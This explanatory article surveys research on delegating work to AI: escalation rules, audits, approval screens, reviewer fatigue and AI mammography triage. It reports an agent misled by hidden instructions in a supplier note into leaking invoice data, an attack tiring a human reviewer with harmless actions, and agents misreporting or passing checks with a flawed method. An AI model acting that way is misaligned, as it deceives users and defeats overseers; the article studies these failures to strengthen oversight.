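A person who delegates a task has to decide before seeing the AI's answer, based on what she can see of the case. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy et al., 2025) models this problem. In the model, the person sorts cases into categories she can tell apart, and hands over a whole category if the AI does better on it than she would. The AI then acts on its own information, which may differ from hers.

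Suppose an insurer receives equal numbers of food claims from households and cafés, and in each group half the claims follow a short power cut and half a long one. The officer knows only whether a claim comes from a household or a café, while the AI has data only on the length of the power cut. Cafés should always receive $1,000, while households should receive $100 after a short cut and $300 after a long one.

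| Claim | Correct payment | Officer | AI built for all claims | AI built for households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, short cut | $100 | $200 | $550 | $100 |
| Household, long cut | $300 | $200 | $650 | $300 |
| Café, short cut | $1,000 | $1,000 | $550 | $100 |
| Café, long cut | $1,000 | $1,000 | $650 | $300 |
| Average squared error | | 5,000 | 162,500 | 325,000 |

Greenwood and colleagues score payments by the square of the error, so large mistakes count heavily. The best general AI pays the average for each length of power cut. The officer never uses it, because it is off by at least $350 on household claims, while her own guess is off by only $100. The household AI scores twice as badly when used alone, but if she gives it the household claims and handles the café claims herself, every payment is correct.

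Redesigning an AI for the cases people will hand it can greatly reduce losses, even when people would use either version. In an example with four categories for the person and four for the AI, the redesign cuts the team's average loss from 54.5 to 5.3. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general, but a developer can see which categories people hand over, retrain the AI on those, and repeat. This often worked well in simulations, though it can settle on a design that isn't the best.

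The model assumes people know which categories the AI handles better than they do. If the officer misjudged this and sent her café claims to the household AI, it would underpay each one by at least $700. A specialised AI therefore needs clearer limits than a general one.

People also can't treat cases differently if they look the same. Suppose the AI fails on households with a backup battery, and the claim form doesn't mention batteries. Even a careful officer will hand those claims to the AI with the rest. Adding a question about batteries to the form would help more than telling her to be sceptical.

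### What an approval screen should show

How well people can tell when an AI is right depends partly on what they see on the screen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents' requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into the report. The agent then asks permission to send a file with an ordinary name to an approved person.

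Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens. That gave 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Sound requests approved | Unsafe requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 91.7% | 45.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 90.0% | 56.7% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 87.5% | 67.5% | 38.6 seconds |
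| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 85.8% | 75.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better screens made people somewhat more suspicious of all requests, but also better at telling sound requests from unsafe ones. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsafe requests grew from 37 percentage points with the short description to 62 with the screen organised around consequences. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising the same facts around consequences may also help, but this is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 points lower with the organised screen, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the organised screen.

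Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a much larger share than an office should see. If only ten in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, those using the best screen would stop seven or eight of the ten and also reject about 140 safe ones. They might also get used to approving requests and catch fewer unsafe ones. Hossain and colleagues separately tested software that blocked suspicious actions without asking anyone. For one agent, it cut unsafe runs from 52 in 120 to six, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. People's attention is better spent on requests that such software can't settle.

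### Explanations, track records, feedback and training

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people judge an AI. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but those gains don't necessarily mean people became better at spotting errors. When an AI is better than the person using it, anything that persuades her to accept more of its answers will raise her score, even if it also makes the wrong answers more convincing.

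Letting people see how an AI works doesn't guarantee better judgment either. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), a study of fact-checking with an AI that showed its work in several steps, 233 participants averaged 66% accuracy across all conditions, compared with 70% for the AI. Chiatti and colleagues gave some participants an editable diagram of what the AI had identified in each video. These participants were more willing to delegate to the AI, but the diagram didn't reliably make their delegation match their trust. Hossain and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased over-reliance unless they made answers easier to check. This suggests that links to the receipts would help a claims officer more than a paragraph of reasoning.

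A track record can correct people's general opinion of an AI, but an overall figure doesn't help them decide which outputs to reject. Before the radiology experiment, participants learned how the AI had performed, studied fifty example X-rays with its estimates, and passed a comprehension test. They still gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The model of delegation suggests that a more useful record would show results separately for each kind of case that people can recognise.

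Feedback and incentives have also helped less than hoped. The fact-checkers remained overconfident even with immediate feedback. Offering some of the radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy didn't significantly change how the AI affected them. But these experiments were short, and months of feedback at work might help more.

Agarwal and colleagues report that 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's help. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit, although the bird and hotel results suggest that the most skilled would. A 2026 reanalysis that they cite found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically. An employer could therefore try showing staff how often their own judgments are right on each kind of case, although a correlation among radiologists doesn't prove that this training would work.

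## How do escalation rules and audits work?

Escalation rules send some cases to a person, and audits check a sample of the cases that stayed with the AI. An organisation needs both, because people who see only escalated cases would miss the AI's mistakes in the rest. Some of the best evidence comes from customer service, where companies handle many similar cases and ask customers how satisfied they were.

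### One refund from start to finish

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent that answers customers of Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. In one transcript, a customer had paid 653 yuan for a product but got a refund of only 598 yuan.

At intake, Alibaba's software lets the agent handle standard problems and sends everything else straight to a person. The agent looks up the order and earlier chats, asks questions and follows a written procedure. This refund counted as standard, and the agent told the customer that it had gone through and that there was no issue. The refund had gone through, but it was 55 yuan short.

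While the agent works, two programs monitor the chat for escalation triggers. One checks for requests beyond the agent's abilities, and the other checks for frustration or doubt. A human worker can also take over without waiting for either. In this case, a worker took over, checked the order, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

The worker's decision depends partly on the information that comes with the case. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) recommends transferring the full context, since customers judge the whole conversation and not just the automated part. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes tools from Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that pass on the conversation or a summary of it, but finds no evidence that the tools test whether the person taking over understands the case. A summary of this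 chat might have read "refund verified, customer dissatisfied", which would have repeated the agent's mistake. It would be safer to show the payment records first, then the reason for the escalation and what the agent has promised, and the agent's conclusion last.

Afterwards, someone should record what the worker changed and why. If other refunds turn out to be short, the company can add a rule that compares the amount paid with the amount refunded and escalates any unexplained gap. This rule would have caught this error before the agent replied, however confident the agent was.

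### What each trigger misses

Companies can choose among several triggers, and each leaves some errors with the AI.

| Trigger | When it sends a case to a person | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The AI's score falls below a cut-off | Confident errors |
| High stakes | The amount or possible harm exceeds a limit | Small errors that affect many customers, and harm that the case file doesn't show |
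| Irreversibility | Nobody could undo the action | Reversible errors that nobody notices in time |
| Novelty | The case looks unlike earlier ones | Familiar-looking cases to which a new policy or fact applies |
| Customer request | The customer asks for a person | Customers who give up, or don't know that anything is wrong |
| Disagreement | Two systems give different answers | Errors that both systems make |

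The most serious gap in escalation rules is that they can miss confident errors, because the AI's confidence is usually the easiest trigger to set up and even a calibrated score is sometimes high when the answer is wrong. If the AI is right on 98% of the cases it scores at 98%, it is wrong on one in fifty, and a rule that escalates only cases scored below 90% would let all of those errors through. Raising the cut-off to 99% would catch them, but a person would also have to review 49 correct cases for each error.

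A second AI helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of cases. If they share half their errors, both are wrong on at least 2.5%, and when they give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to alert anyone. Comparing the AI's answer with a payment record is often a better test because the record doesn't depend on how a model interpreted the conversation, but someone has to think of the comparison in advance.

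Combining triggers covers more errors and creates more work. Six triggers that each fire independently on 3% of cases would together escalate about 17% of cases (1 − 0.97^6).

### When the trigger fires too late

Alibaba tested its agent in a randomised experiment with 647 workers in August 2024. Wang and colleagues then matched 11,069 chats that the agent handled under supervision with similar chats that people handled from start to finish. The table shows the differences, with the paper's logarithmic estimates of duration converted to percentages.

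| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who returned within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor found a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Monitor found frustration or doubt | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
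| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

When customers asked for something the AI agent couldn't do, people took over and restored service quality, though the chats took longer. Customer frustration was a worse trigger for escalation because it tended to appear late in the chat. Workers who took over at that point sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other escalated chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation, and recommend stepping in earlier.

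The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of late handovers. The matching used what was known at the start of each chat, such as the type of problem and the mood of the first message. But the chats in the frustrated group had already gone badly, while many of their matches will have gone well.

The chats in which nobody stepped in should have the opposite bias, since no trigger had fired. Customers still rated them 0.86 points lower than similar chats with people. These customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's style. That is plausible, but a customer who believes a wrong answer won't return either. Someone would have to read a sample of those chats to check whether the answers were right. The agent is more than two years old, so a current one might do better.

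### Why Salesforce let more customers reach a person

The American software company Salesforce put its Agentforce agent on its own help site in October 2024. The first week brought about 126 conversations, and staff read them all. By mid-2025 the agent was handling about 45,000 a week. Executives told VentureBeat that they had celebrated when only 1% of conversations went to a person, until they read the conversations and found customers asking for a person while the agent kept trying to help. They made people easier to reach, and the rate rose to about 5%. (Bernard Slowey, who led the project, has also said that the rate was 26% at launch, so it may have fallen a long way before it rose.)

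Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025) put the handover rate at 4% and said the company did not aim to lower it. Staff study the handovers to find out what the agent lacked. Questions about renewals always go to a person, regardless of the agent's confidence.

A conversation that never reaches a person may still have failed. Salesforce counts three outcomes: the agent resolves the question, a person takes over, or the customer abandons the conversation. If the agent resolved 84% and people took over 5%, customers abandoned about 11%, which is nearly 5,000 conversations a week and more than twice the number that people handled.

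Cases counted as "resolved" need checking too. CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* advises buyers to ask how often customers reopen cases or make contact again. Salesforce charges clients $2 for each resolution and nothing if the customer escalates, which gives it a financial reason to prefer few escalations and a broad definition of "resolved".

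The Swedish payments company Klarna also changed course, making it easier for customers to reach a person while leaving most enquiries to its chatbot. In May 2025, PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that the company was hiring so that customers could always reach a person. CX Dive reported that Klarna's chatbot still handled two-thirds of enquiries, the same share the company had announced in February 2024.

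### How many people a rule needs

Suppose a company receives 1,000 cases a day and escalates 12% of them, and a person takes eight minutes to handle each escalated case. The 120 escalated cases take 16 hours. If each person spends 70% of an eight-hour day on cases, or 5.6 hours, the company needs about three people (16 ÷ 5.6 = 2.9).

The spare time keeps the queue short when several cases arrive together. For a team of three, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of just under four minutes, assuming that cases arrive at random and vary widely in length. If the escalation rate rises from 12% to 17%, the team is busy 94% of the time and the average wait grows to about 43 minutes. Adding one or two triggers can therefore cause long delays, even if the team seemed to have time to spare.

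Now suppose the volume grows fivefold. The same rule produces 600 escalations and 80 hours of work a day, enough for fourteen or fifteen people. If the company keeps its team of three at the same workload, it has two options. It can escalate only about 2.5% of cases, so that the AI decides about 474 cases a day that the old rule would have sent to a person. Or it can keep the rule and cut the time for each case from eight minutes to about 1 minute 40 seconds. The company would still report the same escalation rate, but people would hardly have time to open the files.

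A storm or system failure can be even harder to handle because it may increase both the number of cases and the share that look unusual.

### *Oversight Has a Capacity*

The staffing sum assumes that people judge the last case of the day as well as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C*, after which each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%:

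catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))

Turan simulated a reviewer who catches fewer dangerous actions as they tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan tested this reviewer on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or releasing software. An AI model scored the risk of the less obvious ones, and actions above a cut-off went to the reviewer. Lowering the cut-off let fewer dangerous actions bypass the reviewer, but made the reviewer more tired.

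| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a system that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that escalated 26% of routine actions did not tire the reviewer until the attacker had sent about 100.

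These figures don't show how quickly real people tire. Turan chose the fatigue formula and says the main result follows from it. The simulated reviewer never recovers after a break, and two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. Turan was also the only person who labelled the actions. Three AI personas standing in for human reviewers agreed only moderately about which were risky (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

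The model is still useful for planning, because a company can replace the assumed curve with one measured from its own staff. It could plant known errors at different times of day and record how many its staff catch. If the catch rate falls sharply after the fortieth case, sending more cases to the same person may let more errors through.

### Checking the cases that nobody escalated

The company in the staffing example leaves 880 cases a day with the AI. To estimate how many are wrong, it can take an *audit sample*, a random selection of accepted outputs that someone checks afterwards. Checking 15 cases a day for 20 working days gives a sample of 300. If the auditors find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, as with the insurer's 300 food claims. For any sample with no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

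An error rate just under 1% would still mean eight or nine wrong cases a day. If the auditors find one error in 300 cases, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, or to about 2.1% if they find two. At eight minutes each, fifteen audits a day take two hours and raise the load on the team of three from 67% to 75%.

Auditors have to check a random sample of the AI's outputs, because if they pick odd-looking cases they will miss errors that look normal. They should also reach their own answer before they see the AI's. Otherwise they may accept a convincing wrong answer, and the audit will underestimate the error rate.

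Some designs make auditing easier. Armstrong and Shah describe a technology company, Zeta, that uses a language model to summarise and sort customers' enquiries. Simpler software then sends a fixed answer for each category, because the company couldn't predict exactly what the language model would write. Staff can approve each fixed answer once, so auditors mainly have to check whether the model sorted enquiries correctly. But if the model puts an enquiry in the wrong category, the customer receives a polished, approved answer to a different question. Armstrong and Shah give no figures for how often this happens.

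Random samples often miss rare, severe errors. Suppose four of the month's 17,600 unescalated cases contain a severe error, such as closing the wrong customer's account. A random sample of 300 has only about a 7% chance of including any of the four. If the company knows that such errors occur only among the 400 cases in which the AI closed an account, it can draw its 300 from those instead, and the chance rises above 99%. The company still needs random audits to estimate the overall error rate, because the targeted sample would overstate it. Three errors in 300 would suggest a rate of 1%, when severe errors affect about 0.02% of unescalated cases.

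Audits and escalated cases together show how to change the rule. Suppose one trigger sends people 40 cases a day, and they change only one decision in 400. Reviewing those cases takes more than five hours a day, and the company could probably raise the trigger's limit if an audit confirms that people were really reading the cases. If the random audit keeps finding errors in one kind of unescalated case, the company should add a trigger for it.

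### When the evidence expires

A clean audit describes only the cases, policies and software of the period it covers. Salesforce reported that its Japanese service had an 86% resolution rate after its first 12,000 conversations. The company's *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We’re Just Getting Started* later gave 77% after more than 50,000. If both figures are cumulative, the rate for conversations after the first 12,000 was about 74%. Salesforce doesn't explain the fall. Customers may have begun to ask harder questions, or the company may have changed how it calculated the rate.

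A model update can change the error rate, so 300 clean cases from the old model are weak evidence about the new one. The company can shorten the repeat audit by running both models on the same past cases and reading the ones where they disagree first. If they disagree on 4% of 5,000 cases, reviewers start with 200. The company still needs a fresh random sample, because both models may make the same mistake and new cases may differ from old ones.

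The escalation rate is a poor warning of such changes. If an update makes the AI more confident but no more accurate, fewer cases go to people, which looks like an improvement.

### The delegation contract

In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Holmström (2026) proposes that organisations write these rules down in a *delegation contract*, which is an internal record rather than a legal agreement. It covers the purpose of the AI's work, its permissions, the evidence it needs before acting, its escalation triggers, its level of autonomy, and the events that require people to approve it again.

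AI can have three levels of autonomy. At the advisory level, the AI drafts or recommends and a person acts. Under conditional automation, it carries out narrow actions after specified checks pass. Under delegated execution, it completes a class of routine cases without prior approval. Holmström treats each move to a higher level as a new decision that needs its own evidence.

In an example from billing support, the AI may send a standard reply about an invoice's status only if the invoice matches the company's ledger. It may not waive fees or change payment terms. The case goes to a person if there are contradictory records, signs of fraud or hardship, a repeated complaint or low confidence. A model update, a new billing policy or a change in how often staff overrule the AI requires new approval. The workflow's owner or a risk or compliance reviewer can suspend the AI's authority after specified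 events, such as unsupported claims in its messages or repeated mismatches with the ledger.

The permissions may matter more than the triggers, because an AI that has no technical means of waiving fees can't waive one by mistake, even when it is confidently wrong and nobody is watching. The contract also requires someone to decide openly whether the AI may send messages. Otherwise, it might gain that ability when a designer adds a "send" button beside its drafts.

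Holmström offers a conceptual argument and does not test whether such contracts reduce errors. The billing example tracks complaints, reopened cases and staff corrections, but includes no random audit of cases the AI closed, so it would miss a wrong answer that the customer believed. A company that adopts the template should add an audit sample size and the error rate at which it will suspend the AI.

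### Where human oversight falls short

Checking an agent is harder than checking a single answer, because the agent also chooses how to do the work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. It examines steering (setting instructions and limits before the work), monitoring during the work, and auditing afterward.

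In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the error only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer. An audit that checked only final answers would have missed it, and the same method could fail badly on the next group of flies.

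Examining the method takes much longer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour, so fifteen such audits a day would take more than seven hours instead of two.

People can monitor work more quickly if they know which signs matter. A researcher in the laboratory checked one analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as it walks. If they didn't, an earlier step had gone wrong. But the plot could still look right if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, an easy mistake when moving data between programming languages that count from zero and from one.

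When scientists gave the agent brief instructions, it had to choose more of the method itself and could choose badly. Writing detailed instructions required the scientists to do much of the thinking they had hoped to delegate. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

Passi and Singh argue from such cases that putting a person in the loop can't by itself contain agents' failures. A pause button is useful only to someone who understands what the agent can do, sees what it is doing and has enough control to redirect it. They expect better agents to fail less often but not to stop failing.

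The fieldwork best supports the point about auditing. The team mostly examined agents' records after the agents had finished, so the study provides less evidence about live supervision, and one laboratory can't show how often oversight fails elsewhere. The argument is also weaker where software can block a forbidden action without anyone having to notice it, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Passi and Singh want developers and employers to share the work of oversight. They recommend that developers let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and that employers give named staff the time and authority to stop an agent. They also advise organisations to secure access to an agent's logs before adopting it, since the supplier may otherwise hold the only records of what went wrong.

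## What happened when radiologists stopped reading every mammogram?

Researchers have tested ways of dividing work between AI and people on a much larger scale in breast screening than in customer service. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast. If one or both find something suspicious, whether to recall the woman for more tests is usually decided in a further discussion, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. But *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that the programme in Córdoba, in southern Spain, recalls a woman if either reader asks for it.

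Double reading means checking every mammogram twice, and it still misses many cancers. In Germany it found about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Many of the others appear as *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening (or within two years of a woman's last one). The work is also repetitive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer.

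A Swedish trial and a Spanish one both tried to reduce radiologists' reading with version 1.7 of Transpara, AI software that scores each exam from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of cancer. In Sweden, a radiologist still read every exam, and the score decided which ones got a second reader. The Spanish trial tested a rule that would leave almost two-thirds of the exams unread.

### Sweden: one reader instead of two

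The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, one radiologist read exams that the AI scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main outcome, interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who got a clear result.

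| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. This design could cut readings by at most 50%, because someone reads every exam at least once. The 44.2% reduction implies that about 12% of exams still got two readings.

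The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI. Each group had about 53,000 women, so the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. A European expert panel calls the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

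MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 18%, so AI passed narrowly. The trial gives fair grounds for believing that dropping the second reading is unlikely to cause many more missed cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers. The choice of margin is also a judgment about acceptable harm. With 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a 20% increase would mean about one more for every 2,800 women screened, which some people could reasonably consider too many.

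The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but most of the rise comes from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity in the AI group was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. It would still have been about 78% if the interval rate had stayed at 1.76. Finding more cancers is good if they would have caused harm later. Some never would have, and finding these (*overdiagnosis*) raises sensitivity but exposes women to unnecessary treatment. The expert panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but a tumour's size at diagnosis can't show whether it would have caused harm if nobody had found it.

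The trial also combined two changes, since radiologists in the AI group read fewer exams and had AI's help with the ones they read. That help may have made up for cancers missed by dropping the second reader, so a programme that copied only the triage rule might not get the same results.

### Spain: exams that nobody would read

In the Spanish trial, AITIC, exams that the AI scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them. Two radiologists read each exam that scored 8 to 10, with AI support. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises them.

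The trial included 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. It had a *paired* design, in which the researchers applied both strategies to every woman's exam. This removes chance differences between two groups of women, so a smaller trial can detect a given effect. Because two radiologists read every exam under the standard strategy, no woman depended on the AI alone, and the researchers could identify cancers that the AI would have cleared.

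| Result | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Exams with no human reading | 0 | 19,917 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| False positives | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy cut the number of readings by 63.6%, more than is possible when a person reads every exam. It found 30 more cancers than standard reading. Both strategies found 174, the AI strategy alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24. The AI had scored 11 of those 24 as low risk, so no radiologist would have read those exams under the AI strategy. The other 13 were in exams that two radiologists read with AI support.

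The 54 extra cancers must also have come from exams that radiologists read, since an unread exam can't lead to a recall. So detection improved because radiologists had AI support on the riskier exams, and leaving the rest unread meant that some cancers were missed. It is accurate to report that AI cut the work by almost two-thirds and found 15% more cancers, but readers could take this to mean that reading less improved detection.

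Reading each of the unread exams twice would have added 39,834 readings. If these had found all 11 cancers, each cancer would have taken about 3,600 readings, or 60 hours of a radiologist's time at a minute a reading. The AI strategy found one cancer for every 100 readings. Reading each exam once, as in Sweden, would have taken half as long but might have found fewer of the 11. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time. A programme that is short of radiologists might find more cancers by screening more women, although that would not help the 11 women whose cancers were missed.

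The downside for patients was that the strategy recalled about 220 more women to find the 30 extra cancers. The trial had set a limit of a 5% relative increase in recalls, but the increase was 14.8%, so the strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recall. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, both report that it passed, which can't be right because the increase was almost three times the limit. A programme in which readers discuss doubtful cases before recalling anyone might avoid some of these recalls.

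The results also differed by type of imaging. About 17,300 women had ordinary digital mammograms, and about 14,000 had *tomosynthesis*, which images the breast in thin layers. With ordinary mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, which accounts for nearly all the net gain. With tomosynthesis, detection hardly changed, and these exams included nine of the 11 cancers in unread exams, though those numbers are small. A programme that used mainly tomosynthesis should expect less work for radiologists but little improvement in detection.

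Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, describes a French study in which AI classified 76.6% of 55,589 past mammograms as low risk. But the proposal was to drop only the second reading of those exams. A radiologist would still read every exam once, so total readings would fall by about 38%, less than in either trial. Because the study used past exams, it doesn't show how radiologists would behave if they knew that no colleague would read after them.

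### Where to put the cut-off

The Swedish and Spanish rules use different cut-off scores. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective study of 13,896 exams that AI scored on a ten-point scale, shows what would be missed if radiologists skipped the exams below each cut-off. The sample contained many cancers by design, so the share of cancer-free exams below each cut-off is a better guide than the share of all exams to how much work a normal programme would save.

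| Scores left unread | Cancer-free exams unread | Cancers found by radiologists that would go unread |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 32% | 5 of 949 (0.5%) |
| 1–5 | 58% | 15 of 949 (1.6%) |
| 1–7 | 73% | 26 of 949 (2.7%) |
| 1–9 | 91% | 69 of 949 (7.3%) |

Each increase in the cut-off saves more work, but the last increases leave the most additional cancers unread. Moving the cut-off from 7 to 9 would spare radiologists another 18% of cancer-free exams and leave 43 more cancers unread. On these figures, keeping one reader for scores up to 9, as the Swedish trial did, was sensible. Neither trial tested a combination of the two rules, but a programme could leave exams with the lowest scores unread, give the middle ones to one radiologist and give the highest to two.

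Low scores were also common among interval cancers. In the Norwegian sample, 109 of the 305 (36%) had scored between 1 and 7. Radiologists had already cleared those exams, so leaving them unread would have made little difference compared with standard practice. But a programme that leaves exams unread will eventually have many patients whose cancer followed a normal result that no person had checked. Some of them will blame the software for cancers that two radiologists would also have missed, which complicates liability.

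### Why screening suits this design

The 19,917 exams that the Córdoba programme left unread based on the AI's scores included 11 of the 252 known cancers. A random selection of the same size would have included about 160.

Screening has other advantages for selective automation. Every exam requires the same narrow decision, whether to recall the woman. A recall leads to further tests, and a biopsy can confirm a suspected cancer, so the decision doesn't have to be a diagnosis. Programmes see so many women that the Swedish researchers could enrol more than 100,000 in 20 months. Interval cancers eventually reveal many of the mistakes. Few kinds of professional work have all these advantages, so the trials are weak evidence for leaving legal advice or discharge letters unread.

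But because cancer is rare, the unread exams are hard to audit. At the rate seen in Córdoba, a random sample of 300 unread exams would have about a 15% chance of including at least one cancer that standard reading would find. A programme would have to read about 5,400 to expect to find three. It could concentrate on exams with scores just below the cut-off, where the Norwegian figures suggest cancers are more common, but it would still need to track later cancer diagnoses, which takes up to two years.

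### What the trials leave open

The published results cover a single round of screening. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, the next round should find fewer of them. If the number doesn't fall in later rounds, overdiagnosis becomes a more likely explanation for some of the extra cases. This matters especially in Córdoba, where the AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers but 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Interval cancers can't show whether the extra cases were overdiagnosed either, because the paired design gave every woman both kinds of reading, so a cancer that appears later counts against both strategies.

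Results may not carry over to other programmes. MASAI's interim analysis, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that 2.2% of women in the AI group were recalled, less than half the rate in Córdoba. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that recalls in Denmark fell by 20.5% after AI-assisted reading was introduced. Local reading and recall habits probably explain some of these differences.

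New images can also differ from the ones an AI was tested on. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the AI found 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader found 43.7%, including cancers that appeared over the next 39 months. The researchers then ran the AI on live exams at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. These exams differed enough from the old ones that the AI needed a new cut-off. A programme that had relied on the old cut-off for exams no radiologist read might not have noticed the difference for some time.

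A software update can shift the scores in the same way. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of one model. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, while the share of interval cancers scoring 10 hardly changed. A rule written around "scores 1 to 7" now covers a different set of exams, even though the update looks like an improvement.

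Nobody yet knows how radiologists will read when the easy exams are gone. In Córdoba, about 8 exams in 1,000 contained a cancer that one of the strategies found. Among the exams the AI sent to radiologists, the rate was about 21 in 1,000. Seeing cancer more often could help radiologists stay alert, but it could also make them too ready to recall patients. We can't tell from the trial which effect would be stronger over several years, because radiologists in the programme were still reading every exam for the comparison. Radiologists who rarely see a normal breast may also lose some of their skill at recognising one.

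### What regulators allow

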